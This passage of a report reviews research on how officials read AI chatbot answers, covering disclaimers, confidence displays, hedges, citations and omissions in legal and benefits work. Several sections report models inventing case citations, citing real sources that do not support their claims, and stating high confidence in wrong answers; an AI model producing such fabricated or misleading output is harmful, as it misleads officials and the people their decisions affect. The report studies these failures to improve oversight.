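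The disclaimer most plausibly helped people separate right from wrong advice on the logic questions because they could check the advice themselves. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reminder to verify gave people a reason to reread it. Nobody can verify a count of jellybeans from a photograph in which most of them are hidden, and on that task the disclaimer produced only general caution. Bo, Wan and Anderson offer a different but compatible explanation, that the advice about the jellybean jars was longer and took more effort to use.

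Casework falls somewhere between the logic question and the jellybean jar. A caseworker with the manual open at the right page can check in a minute whether taxi fares are deductible. One who has to find the page first, with a client waiting, may be no more able to check the answer than someone guessing the number of jellybeans.

A warning about a particular weakness gives users more useful information than a general one. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a representative sample of 418 people in the UK each saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Beforehand, the researchers gave some participants examples of confident or unconfident predictions. They also showed one of these groups that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal even though the lesion was the same. Only this disclosure reliably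 affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. Which cases people happened to see had a much larger effect, and their trust did not become better matched to performance as they worked through the 15 cases.

### Warnings that people see every day

Officials may also stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. This happens with other kinds of warning, and safety researchers call it habituation or alarm fatigue. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise this possibility and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users and for tools that people consult only occasionally.

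Their experiment could not test for habituation, because participants saw four pieces of advice and typically finished in under ten minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues studied a single conversation. Habituation could make disclaimers even less effective in daily use than in these experiments, but none of them measured this effect.

Even officials who pay attention to a disclaimer may not have time to follow it. Suppose that checking an answer takes five minutes and that 15 answers in 100 are wrong. A caseworker who obeyed "always verify" would need more than eight hours to check 100 answers, and 85 of the checks would only confirm what the chatbot had written. Few offices have that much time, so skipping most of the checks would be a reasonable response to the workload.

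A disclaimer may even make some readers trust an AI more. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study with 52 people, one respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The numerical results don't establish this effect, so a larger study would need to test it. The ratings are a poor guide to what disclaimers do, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.1 out of 5.

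### Fewer caveats for people who sound like professionals

A disclaimer that comes from the model rather than the interface may depend on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers. They wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, as if from a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a loved one and a person describing their own symptoms. They asked five questions per version, three times each, and collected 35,055 replies. No clinicians or patients took part.

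| Caveat in the reply | Patients and carers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to consult a professional | 95% | 66% |
| Statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice | 14% | 6% |

All 41 models were less likely to advise clinicians than patients to consult a professional. The gap was widest for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice in 86% of its replies to patients and 18% of its replies to clinicians. These percentages are approximate because another language model did the counting, and two people who labeled a sample of replies by hand agreed only 77% of the time on whether the advice was present.

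The replies to clinicians were also more specific. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder, they included a dose 29% of the time for clinicians and 2% of the time for patients and carers. Clinicians were therefore more likely to get information they could act on immediately, and less likely to get a caveat with it.

Much of this is sensible. A psychiatrist asking about a patient is the professional other people should consult, so repeating that advice would waste the psychiatrist's time. But the models were responding to very little evidence of expertise. The clinicians' messages never stated a profession, only used clipped notes, technical terms and the phrase "this patient", and the audit can't show which of these changed the models' responses.

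Officials write similarly. A caseworker might type "client 67, household of one, taxi to dialysis, deductible?", or begin by saying that they process SNAP applications. If models respond to officials as they do to clinicians, that caseworker would get a firmer answer with fewer caveats than a client asking the same question. The audit covered only mental health, so an agency should test this prediction on its own tool.

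The prediction matters because a job title is weak evidence of what someone knows. A caseworker may be asking about an unfamiliar programme, and a judge may know criminal procedure well but never have handled a question about trusts. Both would truthfully call themselves professionals, and both might need the caveat more for the questions they ask a chatbot than for the rest of their work.

When a user states their profession, developers could have the model change its caveat instead of dropping it. "Consult a professional" is useless to a caseworker, who needs to know which section of the manual to read or that the question should go to a supervisor. An agency that wants a notice to appear every time should also display it in the interface. In the audit, 21 models described themselves as unqualified in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. A supplier that switched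 models could unintentionally add or remove most of the disclaimers.

### Reasons to keep disclaimers

The best argument for disclaimers is that some users don't know about the risk they describe. A temporary clerk who has never used a chatbot may not know that a fluent answer can be invented, and one sentence corrects that with almost no burden on the reader. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't. The encouraging results come from short encounters with an unfamiliar tool, which resemble an official's first use of a system more than routine use.

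A good notice can also give an official facts they have no other way of learning. A judge could not have learned from a COMPAS bar chart that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, or that Northpointe had developed it for another purpose. The Wisconsin court wanted such cautions kept current, so if someone validated the tool in Wisconsin, the report would drop the caution or explain the results. A general warning such as "This system can make mistakes" contains no specific facts that would need updating.

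Accountability is another reason to include warnings. Once a caution is in the case file, a defence lawyer can ask how the judge took account of it. *Loomis* also requires judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, which gives an appeal court something to review even if the warning changed nobody's mind. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have gone further and made judges assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would be demanding, since her opinion says the justices repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

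The same notice can shift blame to the person least able to prevent the error. Some students in the Toronto classroom objected that checking the tutor's accuracy should not be their job. A caseworker could reasonably object too if an agency bought a chatbot, never measured its accuracy on local cases and printed "verify all answers" underneath. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection", and managers are as likely to feel it as users. An agency can justify a disclaimer as notice to its staff, but if it also wants them to catch wrong answers, it has to give them time to check and some indication of where to look.

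## Stating confidence in numbers and in words

A confidence display, unlike a disclaimer, can vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a developer estimates that a chatbot has 60% confidence that the taxi fares are deductible. The caseworker might see this estimate in any of these forms.

| Form | What the caseworker might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "60% confident" |
| Frequency | "Wrong in about 4 of 10 such cases" |
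| Verbal phrase | "The fares are probably deductible" |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think the fares are deductible" |
| Marked words | The word "deductible" shaded red |
| Scored steps | "Transport to a doctor is a medical cost: 95%. This client can claim medical costs: 60%" |

Percentages are short, and software can print them without involving the model. But a reader can't tell from "60% confident" what the figure is a percentage of. Stating a frequency requires naming a group of cases. If a chatbot gets 15% of SNAP questions wrong, "wrong in about 1 of 7 such cases" prompts the caseworker to ask which cases those are. It also implies that someone has counted. An agency that has graded a sample of answers can honestly use a frequency, but a model's own guess of 60% shouldn't be presented as a count.

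Scored steps seem the most informative because they show that the doubt is about the client, not the rule. This does not establish whether readers benefit from the extra detail or understand the words.

### How people read "likely"

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had approved it what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he described in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. If experienced analysts could differ that much about a phrase they had agreed on, a caseworker has little chance of knowing what odds a chatbot's "probably" stands for.

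Readers can misinterpret probability words even when those words have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In a 2014 international study, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that readers placed the IPCC's phrases closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

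Definitions of words such as "likely" also vary. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from ten phrases, each tied to a range of confidence. On that scale "likely" means 60–70% and 75% is a "very good chance", whereas the IPCC would call 75% "likely".

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer that followed each of these phrases.

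| Words before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". A chatbot that leaves out its hedge therefore won't seem neutral to many readers.

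The safest verbal display is probably one that software prints from a fixed list with the number attached, such as "Likely (60–70%)".

### Confident wording and long answers

Even without a display, people infer confidence from a chatbot's prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do it. Across several experiments, 301 people in the United States read models' answers to academic and trivia questions, with explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it.

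The models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the academic questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then had the models write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence, and at three lengths. The shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest had a median of up to 115 words. Readers were appropriately more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the long explanations were no better at helping them spot wrong answers (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the bare statements). Explaining a doubtful answer at length may therefore partly offset the effect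 of a chatbot saying it is unsure.

To estimate what honest wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when people answered the academic questions themselves, they were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't have a better one.

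*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations. In the study, 80 people answered logic questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probability for each option got 47.0%. A written explanation from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%.

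This seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, but readers can check a logic question for themselves, whereas many of the academic questions required knowledge they lacked. Each group in the logic test had only 20 people, and even those given the explanation left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

In a separate test by Cohen and colleagues with visual puzzles, the group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but this did not differ significantly from the accuracy of groups with other kinds of AI help. Participants rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations. An agency that asked its staff which display they liked could easily choose one that made no difference to their decisions.

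### Scores for answers, steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays that differ in how finely they divide an answer. The 192 participants lived in the United States, had used chatbots and didn't work in medicine. Nearly all had a degree. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they had a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and they could follow its links or search the web before deciding. Half of the responses were wrong.

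The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. The first saw no confidence information. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole response. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw red shading on words to which the model had assigned a lower probability, and could adjust how much shading appeared.

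| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.8% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| Scored steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 64.6% |
| Marked words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. (Those figures are estimates from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from what the other columns imply.)

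The single score is the form that agencies would find easiest to add, but the experiment gives no sign that it helped. A useful score would widen the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. Here the gap shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 20, or from 31 to 22 in the paper's second set of estimates. However, the researchers found no significant interaction, so they could not show that the displays changed the gap at all, and the experiment doesn't establish that the score did harm.

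Marking words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured readers about specific parts of the text. If red shading means doubt, readers may take the unshaded words as endorsed. Some participants found the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

In casework, word-level marks might also show uncertainty between "deductible" and "allowable" when the model is not uncertain about the rule. They cannot show that an answer omits the condition that the client must be a senior or disabled, because shading applies only to words that are in the answer.

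Participants who saw the diagram of scored steps clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches than those with no display. The estimated rate of searching was 25% with the diagram and 34% without it. Participants with the diagram also reported relying on the AI more and were less confident in their own answers. The researchers think some participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checks. That would worry an agency that wants its caseworkers to consult the manual, although in this test people with the diagram were about as accurate as those without it.

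The displays may have failed partly because their contents were poor. The single score was a percentage that the model wrote when asked. The researchers deliberately did not select responses for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to test what current systems would show, including high confidence in wrong answers. Some participants noticed, and one complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined."

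The answers were also hard to check. One participant said they had verified the answers carefully and were very confident in them, but got only half of them right.

### Hedges in the right place

An earlier experiment on medical questions, by Kim, Liao and colleagues in 2024, had a more hopeful result. It compared first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." with impersonal ones. Villavicencio and colleagues, who modelled their own experiment on it, report that first-person hedges reduced people's reliance on the system when it was wrong and that impersonal ones worked less well. Kim and colleagues' abstract reports that accuracy improved, but a 2026 paper from Microsoft and Harvard summarises the experiment as showing no improvement.

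That 2026 paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, helps explain when a hedge works. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. In the game, a player describes a piece, and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks it out and places it on a board the player can't see. The participants took the player's role and chose whether to accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

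| What the AI's message contained | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 79% | 78% |
| Plus a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Plus hedges that the researchers put on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The original messages often only repeated the player's instruction, so people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Messages that described the piece exposed many mistakes without expressing any level of confidence. In the taxi case, a chatbot could do the same by writing "deductible, assuming the client is 60 or over". A caseworker whose client is 40 would immediately see that the assumption is wrong.

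In the third version, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added the hedges to about half of them. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while acceptance of right moves fell only slightly. No deployed system could place its hedges this way, because doing so requires having the correct answers in advance.

The last version, which is the realistic one, added the same hedges wherever GPT-4.1's own uncertainty was high. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so placing the hedges at random would have done nearly as well. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. The overall differences from the version with only a description were not statistically significant, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit.

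People responded to the hedges in both versions. Better wording would not have made the second set of hedges useful, because the model's uncertainty did not indicate which moves were wrong.

### What to do with a doubtful answer

Flagging doubtful answers accurately isn't enough if nobody can improve on them. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 benefit questions and gets 85 right. If a flag marks 20 answers as doubtful and 10 of those are wrong, it catches 10 of the 15 errors, which would be good by current standards.

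A caseworker could redo the flagged answers from memory. In Los Angeles, unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the test questions correctly. The office could instead send the flagged answers to a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

| What the office does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 85 |
| Has a caseworker redo 20 answers chosen at random | 78 |
| Has a caseworker redo the 20 flagged answers | 85 |
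| Sends 20 answers chosen at random to the specialist | 86 |
| Sends the 20 flagged answers to the specialist | 93 |

Of the 80 unflagged answers, 75 are right. The caseworker redoes the flagged answers and gets about ten right, which brings the total to 84.8. Most of the mistakes were flagged, but the clients as a group are no better off, because the caseworker corrects about half of the wrong flagged answers and spoils about half of the right ones.

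In general, the change in the number of right answers is

*nq* − *r*

where *n* is the number of flagged answers, *q* is the accuracy of whoever redoes them and *r* is the number that were already right. Here it is 20*q* − 10, so the flag pays only if the second opinion is right more than 50% of the time. The specialist gains eight answers with the flag and only one without it, so the office needs both the flag and the specialist.

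The 49% figure may overstate the caseworker's accuracy, because questions that are hard for a chatbot are often hard for people too. In Los Angeles, unaided caseworkers got 22% of the hard questions right. At that rate, a caseworker who redid the flagged answers would end up with about 79 right, six fewer than by following the chatbot every time.

In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people were more willing to accept a system's recommendations when it displayed high confidence in them, which is how a confidence score should work, but their decisions did not improve. According to Poelitz and colleagues, people struggled with the same cases in which the system had low confidence.

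The flag in the example is also better than some real ones. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a rule based on their models' uncertainty would flag roughly 57–68% of wrong moves but also 41–48% of right ones. With rates in the middle of those ranges, the office would send the specialist about 47 of the 100 answers and end up with about 90 right. The specialist would have to be right about 80% of the time to avoid reducing the number of right answers. A busy specialist might reasonably object to reviewing 38 right answers to find about nine wrong ones.

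An office could have the software send doubtful answers to the specialist automatically, so that the caseworker wouldn't have to interpret a number. A calculation by Cohen and colleagues suggests that fixed rules may use confidence better than people do. In their visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same people's responses, replacing a person's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart. The resulting answers were right 69.5% of the time. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to only 20 people's answers, so the size of the gain needs a fresh test.

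For a second opinion, the caseworker could also check the manual or, if a fact is missing, ask the client. The display should therefore show which source to consult.

### Learning what a number is worth

An official who uses the same chatbot for months might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it says it is 90% confident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed that people can learn this quickly if they find out whether each answer was right. They showed 200 volunteers an AI's judgements about which colour of dot was most common in a display, along with its confidence. The displays contained equal numbers of each colour, so volunteers could judge the AI only from its confidence and from feedback on earlier rounds.

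| How the AI stated its confidence | Volunteers' accuracy in the first 10 rounds | In the last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence on wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

Confidence that was consistently too high misled people at first but made almost no difference by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of the volunteers who saw it never learned to interpret it. The task was easier than real life, because the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so clearly that a perfect observer could have scored 97%. Practice would not help people if the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right.

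The volunteers received feedback within seconds. Without it, people may learn nothing about how reliable an AI system is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with chatbots, some of which always argued for the right answer and some for the wrong one. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

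According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the accuracy people had observed in a system had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether they followed its predictions. Stated confidence also affected whether people believed a prediction.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in live trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. When teams revised an answer with AI help, they relied on confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and 52.3% of those decisions were right. They relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, all of which were right. Over the rounds, the teams got much better at picking the right AI when two disagreed.

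The players had good reason to ignore the scores, because the systems came from different developers and their percentages weren't comparable. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A court clerk who asks two products the same question could likewise be misled by trusting the higher number.

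When people get no feedback, an AI's display of confidence may mainly make them surer of themselves. In a fact-checking study in Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI stated high certainty, whichever explanation came with it. This added confidence benefits an official only if the system's stated certainty has proved reliable on similar cases.

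### When confidence helps an official

None of the participants in these experiments were serving caseworkers, clerks or judges. The trivia players were the closest to professionals working in their own field, and they had learned about the systems by watching them answer.

The findings on language are the most likely to carry over to officials. Kent's colleagues were professionals whose work required careful wording, and they still disagreed about what a common phrase meant. Officials may also have their own meanings for such words, since "likely" can be a legal standard as well as a chatbot's way of expressing uncertainty. There is also no obvious reason why a long, fluent answer would impress an official with a heavy caseload less than it impresses other people.

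The lack of improvement in accuracy is less certain to carry over. The medical volunteers had little knowledge of the subject, whereas in Los Angeles unaided caseworkers answered 75% of the easy questions correctly. A flag on a wrong answer to an easy question could give such a caseworker the confidence to reject it. On hard questions, caseworkers resemble the volunteers, except that they can consult a manual, a supervisor or the client. An experiment would underestimate how much a good flag could help in an office if it removed those sources, and overestimate it if it gave people unlimited time to consult them.

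An agency can check whether a confidence display could help before turning it on. Staff would grade a sample of the chatbot's answers to see whether the low-confidence ones are wrong much more often. Caseworkers or specialists would then redo the low-confidence answers under normal working conditions, without seeing the chatbot's version. If their answers are no more accurate than the chatbot's, the display will take up time without helping clients.

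Officials would also need practice with the numbers, because their ordinary work provides little feedback. The agency could reuse the graded sample as a training exercise. Caseworkers would see an answer and its confidence, guess whether the answer is right and then find out. Li and Steyvers' volunteers typically finished 50 rounds in about nine minutes. Benefit questions take longer to read than a picture of dots, and caseworkers would have to repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changed the model. It would still take less time than learning from clients' cases.

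## Giving sources that the official can check

A source lets the official check the answer rather than trust the system's estimate of its own accuracy, as a confidence display requires. In the taxi case, the chatbot could say the fares are deductible and show the paragraph of the manual that limits medical deductions to clients who are 60 or over or disabled. A caseworker whose client is 40 and not disabled would see the problem in seconds, even if the chatbot had missed the age limit and displayed 95% confidence.

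Giving sources helps only if checking the answer takes less effort than working it out from scratch. The sources also have to exist and support the claims. Even accurate citations won't show the official that the answer leaves out a rule or fact.

### What a check costs

The form of a citation largely determines how long an answer takes to check. If the chatbot cites only "the SNAP manual", the caseworker has to search the whole manual. A link to the right chapter helps, and a quoted paragraph with a link helps more. If a quoted paragraph cuts each check from five minutes to 30 seconds, checking 100 answers takes 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours.

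Courts already expect lawyers to give sources that can be checked. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations that lacked page numbers. An answer about a client's file should likewise cite the page. The software should copy any quotation directly from the document, because a model that retypes a passage can change its words.

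### Invented citations

In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI in preparing rulings that the judges had since withdrawn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reports that the Mississippi order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and cited evidence that was not in the record. In the New Jersey case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025), a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the order contained invented quotations from cases.

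Many of these errors would have been easy to catch. A clerk could have checked the parties' names against the court's records in a minute. But both judges said the rulings had not gone through their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi now requires a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so the rule should catch invented cases. The printed copies also let the reviewer check what the draft says about the real ones, provided the reviewer reads them.

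Two other cases involve citations to non-existent law, but nobody has established that AI produced them. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor in England referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J* when recording the decision to continue prosecuting a child. No such case exists, and the prosecutor said the reference should have been to a 2009 House of Lords decision. The High Court called this "unsatisfactory" but found it made no difference, because it rejected the criticisms of the legal principles themselves. Earlier, in July 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service admitted putting AI-invented cases before the same court.

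The other case is a Quebec judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud dispute. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) notes that the case made the courts' work on rules for judges more urgent.

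An invented case can also decide the outcome. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) describes an arbitrator who relied on non-existent cases, probably generated by AI. The court annulled the award because these cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and the arbitrator had effectively delegated writing the reasons to a third party. According to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, the judge wrote that such inventions "often exhibit all the characteristics of genuine quotations".

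Most documented AI hallucinations in court matters come from filings by lawyers and litigants, which officials then have to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (National Magazine, 2026) counts 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions. In 82% of those decisions, the person who submitted the citations had no lawyer. These totals include only what somebody noticed, and they don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases.

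Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and measured how often their citations were fake or attached the wrong name to a real reference. The rate was about 25% for early models. It fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check.

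Software can prevent most of these errors by looking up every citation in a legal database before displaying the answer. Liu and colleagues found that their best automated checker reliably detected non-existent cases. An agency that buys a research tool can therefore reasonably insist on this check, but it can't control the public chatbots that its staff and the parties use.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

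Confirming that a cited case exists doesn't show that it supports the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might reply that the state's courts are split, describe when one court would accept the defence, and cite a real case. But when the lawyer reads the case, it doesn't support that answer.

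Of the 2,203 matters in the tracker Demir cites, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must also fit the jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. A benefits chatbot can fail in the same way if it accurately quotes last year's manual or another state's.

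Models tend to pick the closest available source when none is right. Demir removed the description of a cited case's ruling from passages of court opinions and asked ten models to choose the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the list did not include the right description, so the correct response was "none". The six general-purpose models chose a description anyway for 38–86% of these passages. Five of the six ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, has no such setting.

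Demir also tested four models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose a wrong description in 30% of those cases, but it answered "none" in 26% of cases where the right description was on the list. Demir halved the best general-purpose model's wrong citations by accepting its answers only when one of these models agreed and sending the rest to a person for review.

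A second program can therefore help an official decide which citations to read, but it can't yet replace reading them. Liu and colleagues' best checker, based on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal briefs. Judging from its overall score, about three in five of its alarms were false. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because it lacked access to page information. A clerk without a subscription to a commercial legal database would have the same problem.

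### Error rates of research tools

Legal research tools that retrieve documents were supposed to solve these problems, and some suppliers advertised them as free of hallucinations. Stanford researchers tested that claim in 2024 on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which is less often than GPT-4 without retrieval but too often to use them unchecked.

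In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, put 200 questions about US law to three legal research tools and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. *VLAIR* reports accuracy of 78–81% for the legal tools and 80% for ChatGPT. The legal tools scored six points higher on average than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

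These results can't show how much tools have improved since 2024, because Vals AI tested different products and graded overall accuracy rather than counting hallucinations. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. Suppliers could also withdraw their product before publication, which may have made the results look better. Suppliers have had more than a year since then to upgrade the models.

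The lawyers in the comparison group, who worked without generative AI, scored lower than every AI product on accuracy, sources and presentation. A human check can still help, because reading a quoted paragraph and deciding whether it supports a sentence is much easier than answering a question about an unfamiliar area of law.

### What an answer leaves out

The clearest evidence on omissions comes from the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), which describes a pilot with 22 volunteer judges that ran from December 2025 to March 2026. The court built AI tools that could answer only from approved legal texts and had to quote them word for word. Its staff wrote ten test questions for each tool and graded the answers.

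| Source the tool searched | Quoted the expected passage | Gave a complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Civil Code | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Criminal Code | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The court's family law handbook | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

All 50 answers quoted the right passage, but only 31 were complete. A judge could have checked every quotation without discovering that the other 19 left something out. The ranking of the tools is uncertain because the grading was subjective and each tool answered only ten questions. The court expects judges' real questions to be harder, which would probably make omissions more common.

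Omissions matter even more in summaries, because people use summaries to avoid reading everything. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts, some 50 pages or longer. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

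Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of error.

The decision-makers reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes faster with a summary, a saving of 32%. A sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot can't show what happens when an official relies on a bad one. The saving also leaves out the specialists' time, and any check that takes longer than 23 minutes would cancel it.

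The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave the right amount of information. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said the department had not yet introduced the tool in day-to-day work.

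References would have made it quicker to verify what was in a summary, but not to find what was missing. To find omissions, someone has to start from the transcript and check whether each important point appears in the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes research on software that points out omissions as well as unsupported claims. A simpler option would be to shade every transcript passage the summary cites. The decision-maker could then skim the unshaded parts for anything that matters, such as a threat the applicant mentioned only once.

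### Whether people open the sources

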